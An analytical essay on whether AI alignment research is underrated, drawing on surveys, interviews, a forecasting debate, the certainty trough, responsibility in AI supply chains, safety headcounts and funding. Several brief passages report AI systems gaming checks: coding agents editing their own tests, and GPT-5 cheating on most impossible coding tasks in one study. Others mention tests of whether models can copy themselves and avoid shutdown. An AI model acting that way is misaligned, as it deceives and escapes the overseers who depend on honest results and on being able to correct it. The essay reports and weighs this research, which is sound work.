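The interviews in Gates (2022), *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, are closer to the question because nearly all the interviewees were machine learning researchers. Gates used mainly 97 interviews from early 2022 to look for predictors of how well a conversation about alignment would go. Gates described the search as messy and gave up on publishing the work behind it.

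In the interviews, researchers considered an argument much like Russell's, which used the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Of the 95 researchers who gave an answer, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Some objected that engineers would solve such problems during normal development, and others that testing would catch them before release.

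About 41 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. They were a little more likely than the others to accept the central argument, but many of them did not, and 30 of the 55 interviewees who accepted it had never heard of the field. Many accepted it within minutes of hearing it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers are sceptical mainly because nobody has introduced them to the literature.

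Five to six months later, 51 per cent of those who responded to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for a single conversation, but the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs could have made them less worried. The gap between the two figures is the more interesting result, because it means that most people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs did not report doing anything new at work.

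Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment themselves, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. The figure probably overstates interest among researchers, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Some of those who weren't interested said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Such examples were fairly scarce in 2022, but coding agents that edit their own tests have since provided many.

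According to Field, Gates also found that researchers preferred texts written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers, which tend to be more technical and less philosophical. This fits the good reception of Russell's text in Field's own experiment. The preference also suggests that some researchers dislike the style of the alignment literature more than its conclusions, although they may like a text without being persuaded by it.

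### Eight weeks of debate

An hour may be too short. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 sceptics about AI risk and 11 people who were worried about it eight weeks to debate the question (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. The worried group were all specialists, whom the team found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

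The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for the questions on which their disagreement turned. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried specialists | 25% | 20% |

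The two groups' estimates began 250 times apart and finished about 170 times apart. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the worried group, partly for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

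By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain their remaining disagreement. The study was tiny, and it deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, who may be harder to persuade than an undecided engineer. Most of the sceptics weren't AI practitioners. But it is the strongest evidence available that intelligent people can learn the case for existential risk thoroughly and still reject it.

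The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045.

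Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the history of other species, which have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise traces the dispute over existential risk to people's assumptions about causes. Reading more about alignment is unlikely to change assumptions like these.

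The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report, before 2030, that an AI system could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is an average over both possible answers, so a dramatic finding could change people's views more. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the attack on Hugging Face.

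The sceptics thought the risk was low but still cared about it. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance, since both are far too high. People who think like this could give alignment research a high priority without believing that catastrophe is likely. Many of ESPAI's respondents showed the reverse in their answers on Russell's problem.

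## Whose job do practitioners think alignment is?

A practitioner can accept that alignment matters and still expect somebody else to deal with it. An engineer who builds on a model can't retrain it, and she may assume the company that sold it has checked it properly. Her confidence in that check may depend on how far she is from the people doing it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern in an older technology, nuclear missile guidance.

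### The certainty trough

MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology will trust it most and the people who know nothing about it will fear it. Some of his evidence came from interviews inside the nuclear weapons complex, where people risked criminal penalties for saying too much, as he recalls in Schyfter and MacKenzie's *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018).

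No country has ever fired a nuclear missile in a war, so experts have to infer how accurate the missiles are from test flights and calculations. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, summarises MacKenzie's finding that people who helped produce the knowledge about accuracy were often less sure of it than people who relied on it second-hand. The greatest doubts came from supporters of bombers, a rival weapon, including Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

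On a graph with doubt on the vertical axis and distance from the research on the horizontal, the line starts fairly high, dips and then rises steeply. The dip is the trough. The same three positions exist for AI models:

| Position | Missiles | AI models | Expected doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Specialists in guidance and testing | Researchers who train and evaluate models | Moderate |
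| Relies on it | Officials who used the accuracy figures | Engineers and professionals who use models but don't study them | Low |
| Distrusts the technology or prefers a rival | Supporters of bombers | People who avoid AI | High |

One likely reason for the dip is that a result reaches more people than the doubts attached to it. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, drawing on official documents, scientific papers and 24 interviews. The scientists behind one model wrote that it could be used to "explore" the expected effects of different control strategies. But the government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that such modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under each strategy.

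The same study shows that producers aren't always modest. One group of modellers wrote in a scientific paper that their simulation had often predicted exactly which farms would become infected. A year later, a government review that shared an author with the paper said results for individual farms were too uncertain to be much use. Experts seem to express more or less doubt depending on their audience.

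The trough has other problems. In its post, the reading group objects that the graph puts different things on one scale, since Goldwater's doubts had more to do with politics than with his distance from the test range. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the scientists they worked with, found it hard to separate producers from users. Some users were also better than the modellers at spotting a model's shortcomings. The same can happen in AI. OpenAI's tests missed failures that its employees later noticed in ordinary use.

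### Does the trough exist for AI?

If the pattern carries over, engineers and professionals who rely on models without studying them should be the most confident that the models are aligned. Researchers who test models for cheating should be less confident, and people who avoid AI should be the least confident. The prediction is about trust in the technology, so it bears only indirectly on how much priority people give alignment research. Someone who is sure that models already do what people intend has less reason to want more of that research.

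In NORC's survey, people who used AI daily were four times as likely to trust information from it as people who never used it. The trough predicts this gap, but the gap would also appear if people avoided tools they distrust.

There is much less evidence about the other side of the dip. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophic risks than industry staff, but many may have chosen safety work because they were already worried. Academics were slightly more confident than industry staff that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. If industry staff mostly rely on models and academics mostly study them, the dip predicts the opposite, but the difference was too small to mean much.

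*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of 115 university students, comes closer to a test. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less. Students with a limited or uncertain understanding of language models also trusted it more than those who were confident they understood them. Both results fit the trough, which predicts the most trust among people who use a technology a lot and understand little of how experts judge it. But the study measured trust in a chatbot, which depends mostly on whether its answers are right. One postgraduate in biomedical AI was happy to let ChatGPT correct his grammar, but his confidence dropped when a task involved references. Most of the students were also studying computer science.

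People may also be overconfident in a model's answers because the answers don't indicate how uncertain they are. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that they judge accuracy better when an answer includes wording about its uncertainty. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), human experts who amplify AI's output too much also risk creating illusions of certainty.

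O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that their survey supports the idea, because the researchers closest to AI were more uncertain about it. Their data don't clearly show this. The researchers disagreed with one another, but a group can disagree without any of its members being unsure, as when half are certain that AI will be safe and half are certain that it won't. The researchers were also more positive about AI than the British public. Nine per cent of them said that its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. The public includes people who avoid AI, so this comparison can't show what AI users think.

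Nobody appears to have asked the same question about alignment to people who evaluate models, people who build on them and people who avoid them. A good question would have a known answer. For example, researchers could ask each group how often a particular model cheats on impossible coding tasks, and have them answer with a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure. Suppose the engineers who build on models answered 0 to 5 per cent, the evaluators answered 20 to 90 per cent, and the true figure was 76 per cent, as it was for GPT-5 in one of the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. The engineers would be more confident than the evaluators, but their range would not include the true figure.

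### Passing responsibility along the chain

Even an engineer with doubts about a model may not think it is her job to resolve them. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 article on "dislocated accountabilities" in the AI supply chain. They described AI systems as assemblies of components and services from different people. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that people in such a chain therefore take responsibility only for the components they control directly, and may ignore harm that arises elsewhere in it.

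An earlier study of developers, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that they passed the main responsibility to the user, no matter how responsible they felt themselves. They thought of harm mostly as physical and ignored wider effects on society. The study predates today's chatbots, and fewer developers then built on a general-purpose model that another company had trained.

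Developers who do that can pass responsibility in both directions. The company that trained the model can say that its customers decide how to use it, and the customers can say that they didn't train it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how this can also happen inside a single company, where responsibility shared among several teams and levels of management can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for a bad outcome.

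Two thirds of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. But respondents who agreed may have had different people in mind. An engineer who builds claims software on top of a commercial model could mean the company that trained the model, while a researcher at that company could mean the engineer. O'Donovan and colleagues also found some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it.

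The insurance engineer from the first section has good reasons to see alignment as her supplier's task. Unlike her, the supplier can change how the model is trained, read records of its behaviour in training and run thousands of tests. It would be wasteful for every customer to repeat this work, as it would be for every driver to test the design of their brakes.

However, the insurer, not the supplier, decides whether the agent can edit the tests used to check its work or reach the database of real claims. These decisions can matter a great deal. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and ask for a human, the same model cheated far less on one set of impossible tasks. If the engineer leaves alignment entirely to the supplier, nobody will take precautions like these.

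She may not even know they are needed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks appear only when components from several suppliers are combined. Suppose one company tests a model on the assumption that a person approves each action, a second sells an agent that lets customers switch the approvals off, and the insurer connects that agent to its claims. Each decision could seem reasonable to the people who made it.

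*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes leaving the main responsibility with the company that uses the system, but giving its suppliers a share that matches their knowledge and control. That would give the engineer's employer a reason to ask questions before it buys, though she would still have to find time to act on the answers.

### What employers reward

Suppose an engineer's manager judges her by how many features her team finishes each month. If she spends an afternoon hiding the tests from a coding agent, one feature will be late and everyone will notice. If the precaution stops the agent from cheating, nobody will see anything happen, and she will get no credit for it. She could skip the precaution whether she cared a lot about alignment or had never heard of it.

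The developers in the 2019 study mostly thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations or the law, not ethics. An employer can therefore change what its engineers do by changing what customers or regulators demand, without changing anyone's opinions. Some engineers may have concerns but too little influence to act on them. *It's about power*, a 2023 study by Widder and three colleagues, covers software engineers' ethical concerns and, in the words of its subtitle, what they "(feel they can) do" about them.

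All of this research is about ethics and harm in general. Engineers may think differently about alignment, because it affects whether their own product works. A claims system that pays the wrong people will embarrass the insurer quickly, whoever trained the model. Engineers have the least incentive to prevent failures that are rare, hard to notice or harmful mainly to others, which are the failures that most concern alignment researchers.

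Similar pressures exist inside the companies that train the models. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, current and former employees say AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024, the company was becoming more divided into separate groups and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction.

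Alexander retells an older example that the New Yorker reported. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies could prevent a dangerous arms race. As Hedley remembers it, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This account is Hedley's alone, and he was on the losing side, but it fits what the other employees describe.

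### A field of its own

Practitioners may also see alignment as the job of a particular group. The field has its own funders, such as Open Philanthropy, and its own fellowships. Much of its discussion happens on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead of at the large machine learning conferences. It also has its own vocabulary, and most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with much of it.

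Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues wrote about this community in a 2024 article on "field-building" and the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning its shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite it to support a common criticism that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally. They also argue that the dominant idea of alignment takes a narrow view of human values and AI design.

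This separation could discourage outsiders. A doctoral student who needs conference papers to get a job gains little from a well-received forum post. An engineer may take a problem less seriously if she first hears of it in unfamiliar terms from people whose other opinions seem odd to her. Someone who cares about biased hiring software may conclude that alignment researchers aren't interested in her problem, even though software that discriminates when its developer doesn't want it to is an alignment problem.

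Gates's research offers some evidence for this. Machine learning researchers preferred texts written for people like themselves, and the interviewees who might have worked on alignment mostly named practical obstacles that courses, supervisors and grants could remove. But many interviewees rejected the central argument after hearing it explained plainly, and better courses wouldn't necessarily change that.

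People in or near the community reply that concern about AI was never confined to it. Alexander points out that a large share of researchers in the 2024 round of ESPAI gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 per cent chance, and that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Neither became prominent through alignment research, but both began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023.

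The early alignment researchers also tried to connect their work with ordinary machine learning. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano were a two-person safety team at OpenAI. On a podcast that year, Amodei praised Christiano for thinking clearly about the problem and tying it to current AI. The separation may therefore be partly due to the wider field's lack of interest. If hardly any university department would supervise work on alignment, the people who cared about it had to find money and readers elsewhere.

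The separation is smaller now than it was then, at least inside the largest companies. Google has a vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Meta has a director of alignment and risk. Such positions give alignment researchers colleagues, computing power and access to the newest models. They may also make it easier for everyone else in the company to think that alignment is another department's job.

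### Employees who want a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

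These employees count against the claim that finding AI useful makes people less concerned about it. People who build frontier models are among the heaviest users of AI, and they see the most capable systems before anyone else. Several wrote that the speed of progress worried them. Stephanie Chan of Google has worked in AI for a decade and wrote that its advances keep surprising her, however often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, called the recent pace a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do.

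The statement calls for the tools to slow down but doesn't say that anyone should use them now, though some signatories' comments suggest it asks for more. It also doesn't ask for alignment research. The tools could include better ways to find out whether a model is aligned, but also ways for countries to check that their rivals are keeping an agreement. A signatory might want the second and have no opinion on the first. Still, losing control of AI systems is one of alignment researchers' main worries, and the signatories wanted time for work on oversight.

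Signing also doesn't show what people do at work. Many signatories build the models whose progress they want to be able to slow. The statement explains this by pointing to the competition between companies and between countries, which makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers show how good the result is for the first company:

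| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gets one more point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. In this situation, an employee can sincerely want everyone to slow down while helping her own company race.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doesn't accept this as a full excuse. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is purely coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. He could say that the numbers in the example don't include the danger a company creates by racing. If that danger takes 1.5 points off the value of racing whatever the rival does, racing is worth 2.5 against a rival that slows and 0.5 against one that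 races, so slowing down is better in both cases. A company could answer that slowing down alone would let a less careful rival set the pace, which would make slowing down worth less too. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the companies think their own work is. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the same month that their chief executives called for the industry to pace itself.

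### Who signs and who resigns

The 1,171 signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer their colleagues' views from theirs. If 10,000 people were eligible, about 12 per cent signed, and if 50,000 were, about 2 per cent did. Even a large share would be hard to interpret, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Signing was therefore unlikely to harm anyone's career at those companies, and some employees may have signed because their boss had.

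The signatories aren't all alignment specialists, though. Of the first 20 people listed, five direct research for a whole company, and four have safety, alignment, interpretability or resilience in their job titles. These are prominent people whose names help the statement, so the proportions are weak evidence about the other 1,151. But concern about losing control has spread beyond the specialists to people whose main job is to make models more capable.

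Other employees have gone further. According to The Jerusalem Post, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their fears in videos for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the leading companies were racing each other half blind.

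Public concern had grown since the attack on Hugging Face in July. Alexander reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reports that other researchers also fear the industry is racing ahead while its safety measures fall behind.

Public resignations are also a skewed sample of opinion. People who leave in protest are probably the most worried. Those who leave quietly because they find the warnings silly don't make the news, and neither do people who are worried but afraid to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and others in his position may have signed.

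### Are the warnings marketing?

If employees warn about AI to help their companies, their warnings are weak evidence of what heavy users believe. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion: that a product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to be worth buying, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism, and that governments may let only a few large companies build AI if it is dangerous.

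Alexander argues that all three are false, partly because the warnings are older than the companies. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017 he was already worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate. This is good evidence that he believes what he says, but his company may also benefit, since a sincere belief can be good for business and a company can choose when to publicise it.

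Alexander also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. ESPAI shows that many academics are concerned, which is hard to explain as marketing, but it doesn't compare them with staff at the leading companies. In Field's results, industry staff were, if anything, slightly less worried than academics, which fits Alexander's claim. If warnings were mainly good for business, one would expect industry staff to be more worried. Commercial interests can also favour reassurance. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

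How much people give up by making a warning is a better guide to whether they mean it. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, and it is hard to see how he gained from helping a company he had just left. A current employee gives up almost nothing by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to tell investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose existential risks. This is weak evidence of what its managers believe, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose anything that might go badly wrong, but the warning is also unlikely to be an attempt to promote the shares.

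Marketing therefore doesn't explain the warnings from people who resigned, or from those who gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. It could still partly explain when the companies say what they do and how prominently they say it. Sincere warnings can also be wrong, and sincere experts disagree widely about the risk.

### Heavy users who are also insiders

People can use AI constantly and still worry about losing control of it, as frontier employees do. But besides using AI more than the insurance engineer, these employees know more about how models behave in training, and many joined their companies because they already believed that AI would become extremely powerful. In the UCL survey, people who believed in human-level AI were more likely to worry about alignment. Any of these differences could explain the frontier employees' concern. The certainty trough also predicts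 more doubt among people who produce the knowledge about a technology.

Lawyers, accountants and salespeople at Anthropic or OpenAI would make a useful comparison, because they may use the same models all day without training or testing them. If closeness to the research causes doubt, they should be more confident in the models than the researchers are. If they are just as worried, the more likely explanation is the kind of person who joins such a company, or what people there talk about with each other.

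## Is too little work going into alignment?

Nobody has a reliable count of alignment researchers. Figures range from fewer than a hundred at three leading companies to a few thousand worldwide, and most of these figures cover AI safety as a whole. Whether there are too few researchers depends on what additional ones would achieve, which a headcount doesn't measure.

### Counting people

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* describes an early estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. McAleese (2025) examined the field organisation by organisation in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Olson (2026) looked only at the companies that build the leading models in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her figures.

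| Count | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, early 2023 | People working directly to reduce the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe | 400 (range 200 to 1,000) |
| McAleese, 2025 | Technical AI safety, in full-time equivalents | about 600 |
| McAleese, 2025 | AI policy, governance and advocacy, in full-time equivalents | about 500 |
| Olson, March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | about 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) |

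The counts differ most for individual companies. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers, while Mentat counts roughly 200 safety staff there. OpenAI can't have hired that many people in the six months or so between the two figures. McAleese looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety. Olson's tally doesn't define a safety role, so it may include people who write policy or deal with abusive users. McAleese's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to 85, which would be less than 1 per cent of the workforce that Olson counted.

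McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His 600 includes people who work on jailbreaks and the security of AI systems, so the number working on alignment is smaller. But he has probably missed people too. One reader of his post thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not 30. Another noticed that he had revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the revision.

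These counts are also going out of date quickly. Organizers of short AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. If a quarter of them found research jobs, that could nearly double McAleese's count of 600. The subject is much better known than it was, too. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) describes existential risk as a former fringe obsession that everyone was suddenly talking about, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views. Some of those readers may apply for jobs in the field, but they would still need training.

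Future counts at the companies may be even harder to interpret. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice-president in July 2026. The company has argued that alignment work needs to be tightly integrated with development, which is a reasonable case for the merger. But a researcher in a combined team might spend most of the week on either alignment or development, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

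### Counting papers

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, used a very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles. Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two are missing partly because they publish much of their work on their own websites, but Bosch's presence suggests that the category includes a good deal of research on ordinary machines.

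Another project used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It did not count work on fairness, false answers or general reliability as safety. The safety share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. About 60 per cent of the safety papers over the whole period were on topics that clearly belong to alignment research, such as interpretability, alignment training and supervising capable systems. If that proportion held in 2026, alignment made up about 5 per cent of that year's papers.

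McAleese's headcount seems to show the opposite. He estimates that technical safety staff grow by 21 per cent a year, while one reader put growth among people who make AI more capable at 30 to 40 per cent. If both figures are right, safety is a shrinking part of the field. The conference papers suggest why the two measures differ. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth came from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

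The papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Over the eight years, the conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to misbehave. Researchers often publish on these newer topics outside conferences, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, someone could think interpretability has enough people and control has far too few.

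### Counting money

AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, so the public figures mostly cover grants. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated yearly spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million. Single funders now give more than that. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the biggest funder by far.

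Adding up every funding announcement could count the same dollars twice. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 per cent of the roughly $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025 went to AI work, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund among that research group's supporters. Much of the money also goes to policy and advocacy. Dedicated alignment funding is less steady. The British government's AI Security Institute leads a coalition that offers alignment researchers up to £1 million each, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

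Total investment in AI in 2026 is on course to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Safety grants are perhaps a thousandth of that. This ratio is weak evidence that too little work is going into alignment, because most of the investment pays for chips and buildings, and nobody knows what the right ratio would be.

### What the next researcher would add

The argument that alignment research is underrated is about how valuable additional work would be. That depends on how large the problem is, how much of it the work would solve, and how much other people are already doing.

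Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and will do so for ten years, and a funder could expand the field by a tenth. That would take *N* = 1,000 extra researcher-years. Let *p* be the probability that misaligned AI kills everyone if the field stays as it is, *s* the share of that risk that the expansion would remove, and *L* the number of lives at stake. The expected number of lives saved per extra researcher-year is

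*V* = *p* × *s* × *L* / *N*.

With *p* at 2 per cent, *s* at 1 per cent and *L* at 8 billion, this gives

0.02 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,600.

Suppose the same researcher could instead work on software that catches medical errors, and would save 20 lives a year. On these numbers alignment is 80 times as valuable. Changing the inputs gives very different answers:

| Change to the invented inputs | Lives saved per researcher-year |
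|---|---|
| None | 1,600 |
| The field is five times as large | 320 |
| Probability of catastrophe is 20% | 16,000 |
| Probability of catastrophe is 0.1% | 80 |
| Expansion removes 0.01% of the risk | 16 |
| Both 0.1% probability and 0.01% of the risk removed | 0.8 |

The disputes about headcount matter least. Even if the headcount is wrong by a factor of five, alignment stays well ahead of the medical software. Choosing between the two probabilities in the table, which are close to where the sceptics and the worried specialists ended their eight-week debate, changes the result by a factor of 200. Alignment is still ahead at the sceptics' figure of 0.1 per cent. For the software to come out ahead at that probability, the expansion would have to remove less than 0.25 per cent of the risk.

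The result in this example therefore depends on tractability, which is the input with the least evidence. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of alignment research removes. The reduction could be close to zero if methods that work on present models fail on much more capable ones, or if companies would have found the same methods anyway. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought practical efforts could roughly halve the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 2030. But those efforts included whatever governments and companies could affordably do, so the estimate can't be used for research alone.

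A critic could also reject the method. With 8 billion lives at stake, almost any small probability looks important, and some people distrust a calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs 20 lives that someone can save with confidence. Other work also has billions of lives at stake, so the formula can rank alignment above medical software but below preventing engineered pandemics.

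### Where specialists would put more effort

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists in AI risk what additional work would achieve, and did so more directly than ESPAI asked its researchers. It invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. Most had written a key paper in one of those areas. Only 53 took part, and they rated about five areas each. They rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They rated its tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

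All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or more out of 5 on both questions. This is limited evidence, because the researchers encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well, and most specialists think their own subject is worth funding. Each area also had very few ratings. The top-ranked one, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have, got its perfect score for importance from three people.

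Specialists seem to think that $10 million buys more progress in detecting misbehaviour than in preventing it at the source. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, giving it 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Eight rated methods for eliciting a model's knowledge, giving them 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their two-year limit counts against slow research, so the low scores may only mean that such research needs more time.

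Thirteen of their 15 most promising areas averaged at least 4 on both questions. Giving each of those 13 areas $10 million would cost $130 million. Longview's running total rose by more than that in six months of 2026, so money may no longer be the main obstacle.

At the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, the prevailing opinion was that too little work is going into alignment. Attendees broadly agreed in their memos that the field was short of talent, not funding. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the meeting, and 59 people allowed them to publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25 per cent, and expected AGI by 2033.

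Despite these beliefs, respondents on average leaned slightly towards less work on misalignment. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was −0.14 for resources to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for resources to prevent people from using AI to seize power. When respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy came near the top. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

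These answers are some evidence against the claim that alignment research is underrated, but they don't refute it. The question was about how the existential-risk community should use its own resources. Someone could want that community to move into politics and still want society to employ ten times as many alignment researchers. The wording was also ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others wanted to expand everything. The same critic thought that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk, and that the reading list had emphasised the danger of human takeovers. An organiser replied that many guests had formed their opinions earlier, and that the guests' own votes had moved the memos on takeovers up the list.

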